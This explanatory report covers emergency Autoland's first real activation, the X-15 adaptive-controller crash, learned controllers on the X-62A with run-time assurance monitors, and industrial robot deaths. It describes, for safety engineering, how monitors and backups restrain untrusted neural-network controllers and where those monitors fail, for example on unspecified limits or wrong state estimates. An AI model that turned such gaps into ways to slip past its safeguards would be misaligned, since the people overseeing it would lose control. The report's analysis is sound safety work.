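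The aircraft, a Beechcraft King Air B200 twin turboprop built in 1984, was flying from Aspen, Colorado, to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver with no passengers. A workshop had installed Autoland ten months earlier, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. As the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin rapidly lost pressure and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said in a statement quoted in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* that Garmin's emergency systems engaged automatically and the pilots left them engaged. A synthetic voice on the radio reported "pilot incapacitation". The tower controller, who thought the King Air had no working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and closed the airport to other traffic. Neither pilot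 needed treatment, and the aircraft flew on to Oklahoma City the next day.

Autoland has no learned control. *Emergency Autoland puts Garmin on the bleeding edge of autonomous flying*, an article in The Air Current, calls the system "entirely deterministic". Dustin Kilgore, a Garmin engineer, told the publication that engineers can work out exactly what the system will do and that its behaviour is repeatable. Kilgore said Garmin could have used artificial intelligence or computer vision, but in 2019 no regulator had a framework for certifying software whose output nobody can predict.

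### From activation to engine shutdown

Any occupant can start Autoland by pressing a guarded button. It also starts automatically after a loss of cabin pressure, a period of unstable flight, or when the pilot has been inactive for a set time. *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a UK Civil Aviation Authority safety notice, describes what happens when the cabin loses pressure. A separate function called Emergency Descent Mode acts first. With Garmin's default settings, it turns the aircraft 90 degrees to the left and brings it down to 15,000 feet. If nobody has switched the mode off by then, Autoland activates after a two-minute delay, during which a pilot can cancel it.

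The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes this step as a check for pilot responsiveness, with Autoland taking over if there is no input. The check cannot distinguish an unconscious pilot from one who has decided to leave the controls alone, because neither gives any input. The software was therefore working as designed when it falsely reported pilot incapacitation near Denver.

Once active, Autoland sets the aircraft's transponder to the emergency code 7700, transmits a mayday call and searches for a suitable airport within 200 nautical miles or the remaining range, whichever is shorter. It flies straight and level for 25 seconds to give controllers time to move other traffic, then turns towards the airport. If the aircraft needs to lose height, it circles in a holding pattern. It then flies a satellite-guided approach, raises the nose just before touchdown, brakes along the centreline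 and, on some aircraft, shuts down the engines. A pilot can cancel Autoland at any time with the red autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke. The FAA specifically checked this override after the MCAS crashes.

Autoland does not detect other aircraft, follow controllers' instructions or respond to commands from the collision avoidance system. It may also land in the opposite direction to other traffic. Garmin relied on controllers to move other aircraft out of the way, as they would for any aircraft in distress.

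### A safety case that begins after the catastrophe

In October 1999 a Learjet lost cabin pressure and its pilots stopped answering the radio. Nearly four hours later it crashed in South Dakota, killing the golfer Payne Stewart and five other people. The Air Current reports that the accident directly inspired Autoland. Its follow-up article after the King Air landing is the most detailed account of how Garmin certified the system. Phil Straub, Garmin's aviation head, told the publication that Autoland acts in a "post-catastrophic" situation. Once the crew can no longer fly, a flight is unlikely to end well, so even an imperfect automatic landing is a large improvement.

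Airliners can land themselves in very poor visibility, but their Category III systems must meet a stricter standard than Autoland. They need two or three of each critical item, such as autopilots and radar altimeters, and an airport with suitable navigation equipment. The target for large transport aircraft is no more than one catastrophic event per billion flight hours. Straub said that designing to that level would have kept Autoland out of much of the small-aircraft fleet. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, generally accepted the argument for relaxing some requirements, though neither Garmin nor the FAA would say which ones.

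In its list of certification items that need special attention on small aircraft, the FAA (2025) distinguishes emergency-only autoland from autoland for normal operations. It acknowledges that an emergency-only system may not comply with some "pilot-centric" rules. Under the older version of the regulations, the applicant must then identify those rules, point to compensating features, and ask the FAA to find the result equally safe.

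Autoland's premise of an incapacitated pilot suits the aircraft on which Garmin introduced it. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026) describes them as turboprops and light jets that owners often fly alone, so if the owner has a medical emergency, the passengers have no second pilot to take over. The King Air B200 may also fly with one pilot, but this flight had two.

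Garmin's engineers looked for unusual situations. In a simulator, they placed the aircraft at the bottom of an invented canyon 7,000 feet deep to check that the software could find a way out. They gave less thought to cases where the pilot was conscious. Straub said that Garmin had not ruled out a functioning crew, but had designed Autoland to work if the crew could do nothing.

It was foreseeable that capable pilots would use Autoland. The King Air's flight manual supplement limits the system to emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation, and *Emergency Autoland* (Franklin, 2021), an article for EASA, advises against using it when the pilot is fully able to land. But prohibiting this use does not establish how well the system and a capable crew would work together, so the use remained outside the design envelope. It resembles reasonably foreseeable misuse, although "misuse" may be the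 wrong word for leaving on a system that engaged automatically.

### The same failure rate for two kinds of crew

Garmin has not published a failure rate for Autoland, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that the system fails to land safely once in 1,000 uses, that an aircraft with an incapacitated crew always crashes without it, and that a capable crew flying by hand would lose the aircraft once in 10,000 such emergencies. The expected losses are then:

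| Aircraft lost per 10,000 emergencies | Incapacitated crew | Capable crew |
|---|---|---|
| Autoland off | 10,000 | 1 |
| Autoland on, nobody intervenes | 10 | 10 |
| Autoland on, crew recovers from half of its failures | – | 5 |
| Autoland on, crew recovers from nine in ten | – | 1 |

Autoland prevents 9,990 of 10,000 losses when the crew is incapacitated. If a capable crew uses it and can't take over in time when it fails, it leads to ten times as many losses as flying by hand. The crew would have to recover from nine in ten failures to match the safety of flying by hand. A wrong turn at 15,000 feet leaves time to recover, but a failure just above the runway may leave only a second or two.

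Two assumptions behind the capable crew's figures could be wrong. Flying by hand may be more dangerous than usual, for example in cloud and ice over mountains. If the crew's own risk rose above one in 1,000, Autoland would be the better choice even with nobody watching it. The crew might also not stay capable. Let u be the chance that both pilots pass out after cancelling Autoland and that nothing brings it back. The chance of losing the aircraft by hand is then

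(1 − u) × 0.0001 + u

which reaches Autoland's 0.001 when u is about 0.0009, or nine in 10,000. A small risk of both pilots losing consciousness would therefore be enough to justify leaving the system on. For the King Air crew that risk was probably smaller still, since both pilots had oxygen, and pilot inactivity is itself one of the triggers for Autoland.

The successful landing provides almost no information about Autoland's failure rate. A system that failed half the time would have had an even chance of succeeding on its first use. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 activations without a failure. The evidence for Autoland's reliability therefore has to come from Garmin's flight tests and failure analysis, which the company has not published in detail.

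### What a supervising pilot lacked

The King Air's pilots first ran into Autoland's limits on the radio. While the system is active, the occupants can transmit only on the emergency frequency, 121.5 MHz. Max Trescott, a pilot and podcaster who was flying nearby, recorded one of the crew remarking on this. Another pilot replied, "It's not going to let you switch unless you cancel the Autoland." AvBrief's *So Who's Really in Charge Here?* points out that the crew had to choose between cancelling Autoland to talk normally and leaving it on while they monitored it. One fixed frequency is a sensible simplification for a frightened passenger, but a pilot may need others to correct a false report of incapacitation. Ryan Barstad, a corporate pilot who had just taken off from the airport, heard a crew member report the loss of pressure, apparently through an oxygen mask, but the tower controller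 still described the aircraft as having no radio.

Autoland also has no programmed go-around, the manoeuvre in which a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. If a vehicle or another aircraft is blocking the runway, Autoland lands anyway. A supervising pilot would have to notice the obstruction, cancel the system and fly the go-around by hand. The pilot would first have to know that Autoland cannot do this, and The Air Current found no mention of the limitation in the flight manual supplement.

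The supplement gives only a general description of how Autoland works. It covers faults that a pilot might find before departure or after an unintended activation, but not what could go wrong during the approach. The Air Current could not establish whether any operator had formal training or standard procedures for pilots who monitor the system. The touchscreens also reflect the original assumption that the pilot would be unable to fly. Garmin meant them to keep passengers' hands away from the flight controls and the disconnect button, because it worried that panicking passengers would interfere.

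Garmin could fill the gaps in the supplement by writing down the fixed rules that Autoland follows. The maker of a learned controller could only partly fill such gaps this way.

### Two views of the crew's decision

Buffalo River Aviation called the decision conservative, citing cloud, mountains, active icing, the unknown cause of the pressure loss and the all-or-nothing design of Garmin's system. It said the pilots monitored Autoland throughout and were ready to take over if anything went wrong. It also cited the US regulation that gives the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft and allows the pilot to deviate from any rule to the extent an in-flight emergency requires.

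Whether that regulation covers the decision depends on the word "requires". The supplement restricts Autoland to incapacitation, so the crew needed a reason to depart from it. An unexplained loss of pressure in icing conditions is a plausible reason, but the crew also had a trained alternative, the manual emergency descent. King Air pilots practise it in the simulator until it becomes instinctive, according to *Autoland in Practice*, a note from the pilot training school BGS. The FAA described the limits on Autoland more loosely than the supplement does, telling The Air Current that partially incapacitated pilots may activate the system and that pilots may not use it "unless there is an emergency".

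Much of the criticism came from other pilots in the comments under news reports. One reader of Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* argued that the system kept a depressurised aircraft at 18,000 feet for ten minutes while crossing a mountain range, when a capable crew could have turned towards lower ground and descended almost at once. Autoland's broadcast partly supports this, since at one point it reported the aircraft two miles from the airport and 19 minutes from landing. Readers of Niles's *Autoland Crew ‘Consciously’ Let System Take Over (Updated With Operator Statement)* objected that the false report of incapacitation had tied up controllers and emergency services. Another reader replied that withdrawing the emergency call, and perhaps having to repeat it, could have caused more confusion.

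The commenters were not on board, and the operator had an interest in defending its crew. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current's follow-up appeared. On the public evidence, leaving Autoland on at first was reasonable while the pilots dealt with the pressure loss and made sure their oxygen was working. Keeping it on all the way to the runway is harder to justify, because by then they had had time to recover, and a failure during landing would have left them the least time to act.

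### Who answers for the landing

Designing a system to work without pilot input can make it safer. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation certification, told The Air Current that automating every task within a function is generally safer because people and machines have fewer chances to make errors when interacting. Digital engine controls work this way. Garmin's design also avoided this interaction, but the conscious crew reintroduced it. They also reintroduced the pilots' accountability, which Dietrich said can rest only with people or organisations.

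The Air Current judged that the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame if the landing had failed, whether or not they had the information to supervise the system properly. It is fair to hold them responsible for what they could know, including their own condition, the weather and the fact that one button would return control. It would be much less fair to blame them for failing to anticipate that Autoland would not go around, if nobody had told them. Garmin, which wrote the system's rules, and the FAA, which approved the supplement, would be responsible for that omission.

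Reliable Robotics is developing an autopilot for every phase of a normal flight. Brandon Suarez of the company said that its engineers ask what information and control a person needs to be accountable for an aircraft. The company intends a pilot to supervise the system, at first on board and later from the ground, so the system has to meet the full standards for small aircraft, and the company spends much of its development time on the interface.

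Some pilots compare Autoland with the whole-aircraft parachute that Cirrus introduced in 1998. The parachute also drew criticism when pilots used it in aircraft they might have landed by hand, but its use is now normal, and Cirrus credits it with saving 270 lives. The comparison supports tolerance towards pilots who use emergency equipment early. It is less helpful for judging accountability, because a pilot cannot cancel a parachute once it has opened and has no approach to supervise.

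### Since the landing

The FAA announced an investigation within days, while the NTSB was still collecting information to decide whether the event met its criteria for one, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*. The FAA later said that follow-up action might include changes to training and procedures. Neither agency appears to have published findings by early December 2026, and no revision of the flight manual supplement is known. Garmin told AIN in 2026 that it was learning from the event and that the system had performed as expected.

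Daleo (2026) reported in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that the King Air landing was still the only recorded real-world activation in October 2026. By then, more than 2,500 aircraft had the system, up from the 1,700 that Garmin gave FlightGlobal after the landing. In *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, Walsh (2026) counted more than 15 equipped models, including business jets certified that year. If Autoland spreads to more aircraft that routinely carry two pilots, a larger share of its automatic activations will probably occur while at least one pilot can still fly.

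## Flight controllers that adapt or learn: the X-15 and the X-62A

Garmin's engineers could work out in advance what Autoland would do. Such predictions are harder when a flight controller changes its own settings in the air, as one did on the X-15 rocket plane in the 1960s, or when engineers train the controller instead of writing its rules, as they have for the X-62A, a modified F-16. The X-15's controller followed a fixed rule for adjusting one number for each axis of rotation, and learned nothing from data. Those adjustments were enough to take the controller outside the conditions in which the rule worked.

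### How the MH-96 set its own gain

A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet. The rocket plane climbed as high as 354,200 feet, where the air is so thin that the tail surfaces had almost no effect and the aircraft steered with small thrusters. As it fell back, the surfaces rapidly regained their effect. Dampers, which are control loops that oppose unwanted rotation, helped the pilot. A damper's gain is the number of degrees it moves a surface for each degree per second of rotation. Thin air requires a high gain because each degree of movement does little. In dense air, the same gain makes the corrections so strong that the aircraft overshoots and oscillates.

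On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the flight controller's gains. The third had Honeywell's MH-96, which set them automatically. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the MH-96 raised each gain to the critical gain, where the control loop began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability. It measured the size of this oscillation and adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset level. The method needed no airspeed measurements and no accurate prior knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. Over 65 flights, pilots generally rated the MH-96 about as highly as the conventional dampers. They preferred it for flights out of the atmosphere, where its high gain damped oscillations before the air loads built up.

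The flights also showed that the gain could become too low or too high. Pilot commands, turbulence and electrical noise could lower the gain when the aircraft needed it, while slack in the mechanical controls could hide an oscillation and let the gain rise too far. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll. On two flights it briefly became uncontrollable in roll because the pitch axis was using all the available control.

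### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams took off with a full schedule of experiments. One used a motor-driven probe in a wingtip pod, which was operating at high altitude for the first time. Management had not required environmental tests of such equipment because it did not consider the equipment critical to flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs what followed.

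| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The B-52 releases the X-15 |
| 10:31:07 | At about 90,000 feet the probe's motor starts arcing and disturbs the electrical system |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument malfunction lights |
| 10:31:34 | He switches his attitude display to its second mode |
| 10:31:40 | He rocks the wings for an experiment, exceeds the planned bank angles, and the nose starts drifting to the right |
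| 10:32:28 | He reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 10:33:05 | He takes direct control of the thrusters with the left-hand stick |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted 45-degree dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 starts driving the control surfaces back and forth |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

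The MH-96 engaged the thrusters according to its gain values, so electrical noise that lowered the gain could also disengage the thrusters. This fits Barshi and colleagues' finding that Adams had only intermittent thruster control while rocking the wings.

The display made things worse because Adams had switched an instrument from its normal mode to a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally. When he took over the thrusters, his inputs were consistent with reading the instrument in its normal mode, and he did not correct the drift in heading. Investigators had also speculated that he was prone to spatial disorientation, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that it affected him during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

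Ground controllers also had warnings, including erratic telemetry starting one minute after launch. They nevertheless told Adams at 10:33:25 that he was a little high but in "real good shape". Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when the malfunctions appeared.

Adams came out of the spin with about 24 seconds left. The procedure required him to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to the left-hand stick. He had not done so, and doing so would probably have prevented the final oscillation. NASA's 1971 report attributes the break-up to violent motions left over from the spin, which the controller could no longer damp. Barshi and colleagues instead blame the loads from the oscillating control surfaces. In both accounts, the controller's instability removed the last chance of recovery. *A Comprehensive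 Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) called the crash the only accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

### Why saturation defeated the gain rule

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), reconstructed the quantity that drove the gain as

y = |G(δ)| − k

Here δ is the controller's output and k is the largest acceptable oscillation. G is a filter that passes only frequencies near half a cycle per second, where they expected instability to appear. The gain goes down when y is positive and up when y is negative. The rule is therefore based on the assumption that a higher gain is safe when the filter detects no oscillation.

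Saturation breaks this assumption. A component is saturated when it has reached its limit and a larger demand no longer changes its output. Suppose the electronics can command at most 15 degrees of surface movement, a large pilot input calls for 18 degrees, and the loop is already oscillating by 2 degrees either way. The demand swings between 16 and 20 degrees, but the output stays at 15. The filter detects no oscillation, y equals −k, and the gain rises although it is already too high. The numbers are invented, but NASA found this mechanism in the in-flight incidents, where large, slow signals saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation.

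The growing oscillation then reached a second limit: the surfaces could move no faster than 26 degrees per second. A surface oscillating A degrees either way at f cycles per second needs a peak speed of 2πfA, which is 63 degrees per second for 20 degrees at half a cycle per second. The surface falls behind, and its late correction can push the aircraft further in the direction it is already rotating. Halving the gain would halve the required speed to 31 degrees per second, which is still too fast. The oscillation can therefore sustain itself even after the gain starts to fall.

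Dydek and colleagues also simulated the accident, representing the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand pitch and roll surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak and went into a spin, and its gain began to cycle. Unlike the real aircraft, it did not rock its wings excessively or recover from the spin. The simulation shows one set of conditions that could have caused a similar loss of control, but the NASA accounts describe electrical noise and intermittent thrusters, not a surface that had lost most of its effect. The simulation also does not include a pilot reading a display. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) later used reconstructed flight data and gave more weight to how the failures and the display design affected the pilot's decisions.

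Dydek and colleagues propose a redesigned controller that compares the aircraft's motion with that of a reference model with the desired behaviour. Part of the difference e between the two motions, e_Δ, arises only because a control surface has reached its limit, and changing the gains cannot correct it. The controller therefore calculates e_Δ and adapts only to the remainder, e − e_Δ. In simulation, it completed the manoeuvre at which the MH-96 failed.

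Dydek and colleagues conclude that all 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. That goes too far, because their stability proof assumes a known limit on how far each control surface can move, whereas in the final oscillation the surfaces reached the limit on how fast they could move. Still, the accident did not discredit adaptive control. The controller planned for NASA's Space Launch System rocket uses concepts from the X-15's, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

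### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The US Air Force Test Pilot School uses the X-62A, a two-seat F-16D, to imitate other aircraft and test control software. In 2023 the Air Combat Evolution programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, began using AI agents to fly it in close-range dogfights against a crewed F-16, according to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*. Engineers commonly train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions in a simulator and shifts towards those that earn more reward. Unlike the MH-96, the trained network usually stays fixed in flight, so the main concern is how it responds to inputs unlike those in its training.

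Until recently the agents received simulated target data. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed the lack of real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents among the aircraft's limits as a testbed. The Test Pilot School addressed the lack of real sensors in April 2026, when an agent used live infrared data to intercept a real T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). At the same time, the school tested safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user, as EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports.

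The X-62A has several layers of protection. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes them in its plan for a hypothetical test. Experimental software may use only part of the F-16's flight envelope. If it crosses certain limits, automatic safety trips switch it off and restore normal F-16 handling. A safety pilot can also take control at any time. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* reports that all the test flights carry a safety pilot. The hypothetical test would take place only in daylight and good visibility, and the safety pilot would take over if another aircraft came close. These restrictions would make the test safer, but it would then provide no evidence of how the network behaves at night or in traffic.

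The published results contain little about unexpected behaviour. Lockheed Martin reports 27 successful intercepts, but not the number of attempts, how often a trip occurred, or how often the safety pilot intervened. The missing figures would be more useful for judging safety than the number of successes.

### Newer aircraft without a pilot on board

The Air Force is now testing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets with no safety pilot aboard that are meant to accompany crewed fighters. It wants 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*). In October 2026, it controlled one prototype, the YFQ-44A, from an F-22 in flight (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). Another, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, has fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A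 Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was destroyed. General Atomics and the Air Force reviewed the accident together, and the company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes it to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* describes the autopilot as a new, high-performance design made for the prototype.

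Neither account describes the autopilot as learned. The YFQ-42A can also carry separate mission software. Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* describes this software as connected to the flight control system and taking mission-level commands from an operator. The crash is therefore not evidence that a learned controller failed. Flights resumed about a month later with corrected software. An Air Force colonel told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash supported the policy of accepting risk in testing instead of in operation. That policy is reasonable for an uncrewed aircraft over a desert, provided the tests include the conditions the aircraft will later meet.

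### Run-time assurance

Engineers cannot yet prove much about how a large neural network will fly an aircraft. Run-time assurance avoids the need for such a proof by placing simpler, verified software between the network and the aircraft. It works as follows:

1. The untrusted controller, which may be a neural network or a person, proposes a command.
2. A monitor uses the aircraft's estimated state and a model of its motion to predict whether the command would lead across a safety boundary, or so close that the backup could no longer prevent a crossing.
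3. If not, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If so, a simpler backup controller takes over and flies a prepared manoeuvre, such as a turn or a climb.
5. Once the aircraft is safe again, the untrusted controller regains control. In a "latched" design, it must first wait until specified conditions are met.

The F-16's ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, has worked this way in service since 2014 and has no learned component. It monitors the human pilot and, just before a crash becomes unavoidable, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) credits it with saving 13 pilots. Its designers ranked avoiding harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions, because pilots switch off systems that intervene needlessly.

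An aircraft flying straight at a geofence, the edge of its permitted airspace, shows how early the backup must act. Suppose it flies at 200 metres per second and the backup is a level turn banked at φ = 60 degrees. The radius of the turn is

R = V² / (g tan φ) = 200² / (9.81 × 1.73) ≈ 2,354 metres

The aircraft needs this distance to turn parallel to the fence. Detection and switching take half a second and rolling into the turn takes another second. If the aircraft flies straight ahead during that time, it covers 200 × 1.5 = 300 metres. The backup must therefore take over at least 2,654 metres from the fence. If it does so at exactly that distance, small errors have the following effects:

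| What differs from the assumptions | Distance flown beyond the fence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 m |
| Switching takes one second longer | 200 m |
| The aircraft is flying at 220 m/s, not 200 | about 520 m |
| A wind of 20 m/s blows towards the fence | about 410 m |

The speed error matters so much because turn radius grows with the square of speed. Designers can add a margin for such errors, but a larger margin makes the backup intervene more often when the original controller is doing nothing wrong.

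An abrupt switch can also disrupt the flight. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gradual version called Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024. It calculates the smallest safety margin h along the path that the backup would fly, and mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh)

Far from the boundary, λ is close to zero and the pilot has control. At the boundary, λ is one and the backup has full control. The constant β determines how gradually control passes between them.

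A human pilot, not an AI agent, flew all the tests and deliberately tried to break the limits. Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, which covered the load on the aircraft, altitude, a geofence and combinations of these. The load briefly exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, because the software limited only the commanded load and its model of the control system was too simple. The aircraft also bounced gently near the altitude limits as control alternated between the pilot and the backup. The tests are good evidence that the method can restrain a hostile input on a real fighter. However, a network could produce faster or stranger command sequences than a test pilot, and these flights did not test that.

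### Where the protection ends

Run-time assurance enforces only the limits that somebody has specified. During some of the Guardrails tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly. None of the limits covered this, and the model of the aircraft's motion had no equation for airspeed because Guardrails did not control it. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack, which would probably help. However, the monitor could not have found this problem. The team found it because they were flying the aircraft with a pilot on board.

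The monitor also depends on its estimate of the aircraft's state. If it had used the YFQ-42A autopilot's figures for weight and centre of gravity, it could have predicted a safe path for an aircraft that was about to crash. A wrong estimate could also make it intervene when nothing is wrong, as MCAS did. Independent sensors reduce this danger. The monitor can also check whether the aircraft is responding as its model predicts, though just after take-off there may be little time to act on the result.

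The backup may not suit the situation even when the monitor is right. Guardrails' backup turn assumes that the aircraft is upright, with a bank angle below 90 degrees. The X-15 left its spin upside down, in a steep dive, with its control surfaces about to saturate. A level turn would not have helped, and a backup that used the same surfaces might have been unable to control the aircraft. Backups for other dangers are even harder to design. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used run-time assurance to correct a neural network when a simulated X-62A was on a collision course with another aircraft, but concluded that developing the required backup controllers still needed significant research.

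### Certifying learned components

Testing alone cannot show that a flight controller meets the airliner target of one catastrophic event per billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft would have to fly day and night for more than 300 years without a failure to provide enough evidence. Certification therefore relies on evidence about how engineers specified, built and checked the software. Much of this evidence is missing for a neural network because nobody wrote the rules it follows.

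As of 2023, regulators were exploring a replacement called learning assurance. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) describes studies of it by the FAA and EASA with the company Daedalean. The learning assurance process has four main stages: collecting the data, training the model, implementing it on the aircraft and verifying the result. The FAA study flight-tested a neural network that finds runways in camera images, as a possible backup for satellite navigation. The network detected runways from up to five kilometres away, and the study found the process compatible with the FAA's regulatory framework. This research finding did not amount to approval of the network for general use.

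A system that finds a runway in images is easier to certify than one that flies the aircraft, because a person can mark the right answer in each image. An agent trained by reinforcement learning chooses a long sequence of actions, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Hobbs and Li noted in 2023 that the existing roadmaps dealt mainly with perception and that criteria for reinforcement learning needed more research. By then, SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, had formed a joint group, G-34/WG-114, to develop a common standard for learned components.

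Hobbs and Li consider run-time assurance the most likely route to certification until engineers can prove more about the networks themselves. The standards body ASTM had already published a recommended practice for it, F3269-21, which covers uncrewed aircraft with functions too complex to verify. An applicant using run-time assurance has less to prove about the network, but must justify the choice of boundaries, show that the state estimate is accurate, and show that the backup suits every condition in which the aircraft will fly.

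## Industrial robots: workers inside the guarded area

Run-time assurance lets an untrusted controller operate and corrects it when it nears a limit. Factories have usually protected people from robots more simply, with a fence. Most of these robots are conventional automation. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes a typical one as an arm whose motors strictly execute the program written for the production line, whatever is in the way.

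### The fence and its premise

In the classic design, a fence surrounds everything the arm can reach. Engineers call the enclosed area a cell. Staff enter through a gate with an interlock, a switch that cuts the robot's power when the gate opens. To restart production, someone closes the gate and presses a reset button outside. In simplified form, the rule is:

robot may run at full power = gate closed AND reset pressed AND no emergency stop

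People are safe if the cell is empty, but the rule does not include that condition. The designers infer from the closed gate that nobody is inside. This inference is usually sound during normal production, because parts enter and leave on conveyors and nobody needs to go in. It is least reliable after a fault, when someone may have to go in to find out why production has stopped.

### Five accidents

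Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, died on 25 January 1979 in an automated parts store. One-ton robotic vehicles with no AI component used mechanical arms to move parts to and from tall racks. Because the vehicles did the fetching, nobody was supposed to have to be in the racks while they were running. That day the inventory system had a fault, according to Posch, and somebody asked Williams to retrieve parts by hand. Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* says instead that the robot was too slow. Williams climbed to the third level, where the arm of a still-active vehicle struck him from behind. The robot kept working, and nobody found him for half an hour. His family argued in court that it had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, and a jury ordered the manufacturer to pay them $10 million.

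In July 1981 Kenji Urada, a repairman at a Japanese factory, went in to fix a robot arm. The safeguard relied on people entering by unhooking the safety fence, which cut the robot's power. Urada climbed over the fence instead, so the power stayed on. According to Posch, he then accidentally activated the robot while it was in manual mode, and it crushed him. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) summarises what is apparently the same accident, but says the robot was already running when he climbed in. His colleagues did not know the controls and failed to stop the robot, although opening the fence would have stopped it. This robot had no AI component either.

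On 5 February 2019, a US employee who was troubleshooting a laser entered the machine through its interlocked door and closed it. The robot arm then struck the employee, who needed hospital treatment. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* gives this brief account from the records of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. Closing the door met the first condition of the rule while a person was inside. The account does not explain why the employee closed the door or what set the arm moving. Perhaps the laser would run only with the door shut, so nobody could have watched the fault from inside with it open. The account mentions no AI component.

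SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes a death that happened in a similar way on 2 December 2024. An 18-year-old entered a robot enclosure to clean a sensor, and the sensors at the entrance stopped the robot. This safeguard did not prevent a restart while he was inside, and a coworker who did not know he was there reset the machine from the control panel. The summary does not mention an AI component.

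On the evening of 7 November 2023, a robot killed a man in his forties at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. This is the best-known recent case and the one most often described as a failure of machine perception. The Korea Times (2023) reported, citing police, that the robot appeared to have malfunctioned and identified him as a box. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*, police believed this the day after the accident.

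By the following day the police account had changed. Kim gives the new account in *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, a report for the Associated Press. The man worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check whether the machine was working properly. It seized him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries. Kang Jin-gi, the head of investigations at the local police station, said that the robot was not an advanced AI machine and simply picked up boxes and put them on pallets. A second, anonymous official said that the man appeared on security footage to be carrying a box as he approached the robot, and that this had probably triggered it. The official rejected the idea that the robot had mistaken a human for a box.

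The two explanations imply different failures. A robot can mistake a person for a box only if its software has some way of telling them apart. In the later account, a sensor designed to detect boxes detected one, and the programmed movement began. In that case, the sensor may have worked correctly, and the mistake was to assume that no person would be holding a box within its view. But a sensor fault is still possible. The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* reports that sensor problems had delayed a test run by two days and that the man was checking the sensor before the run. When Kim's report appeared, police were still investigating possible defects, the machine's design and human error.

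### What the injury figures cover

The newest national count of robot-related work deaths in the US ends in 2017. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in 26 years, or about 1.6 a year. Layne, of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research institute, searched a government census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each match to confirm that a robot had played a part. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024, updated October 2026) still cites the study.

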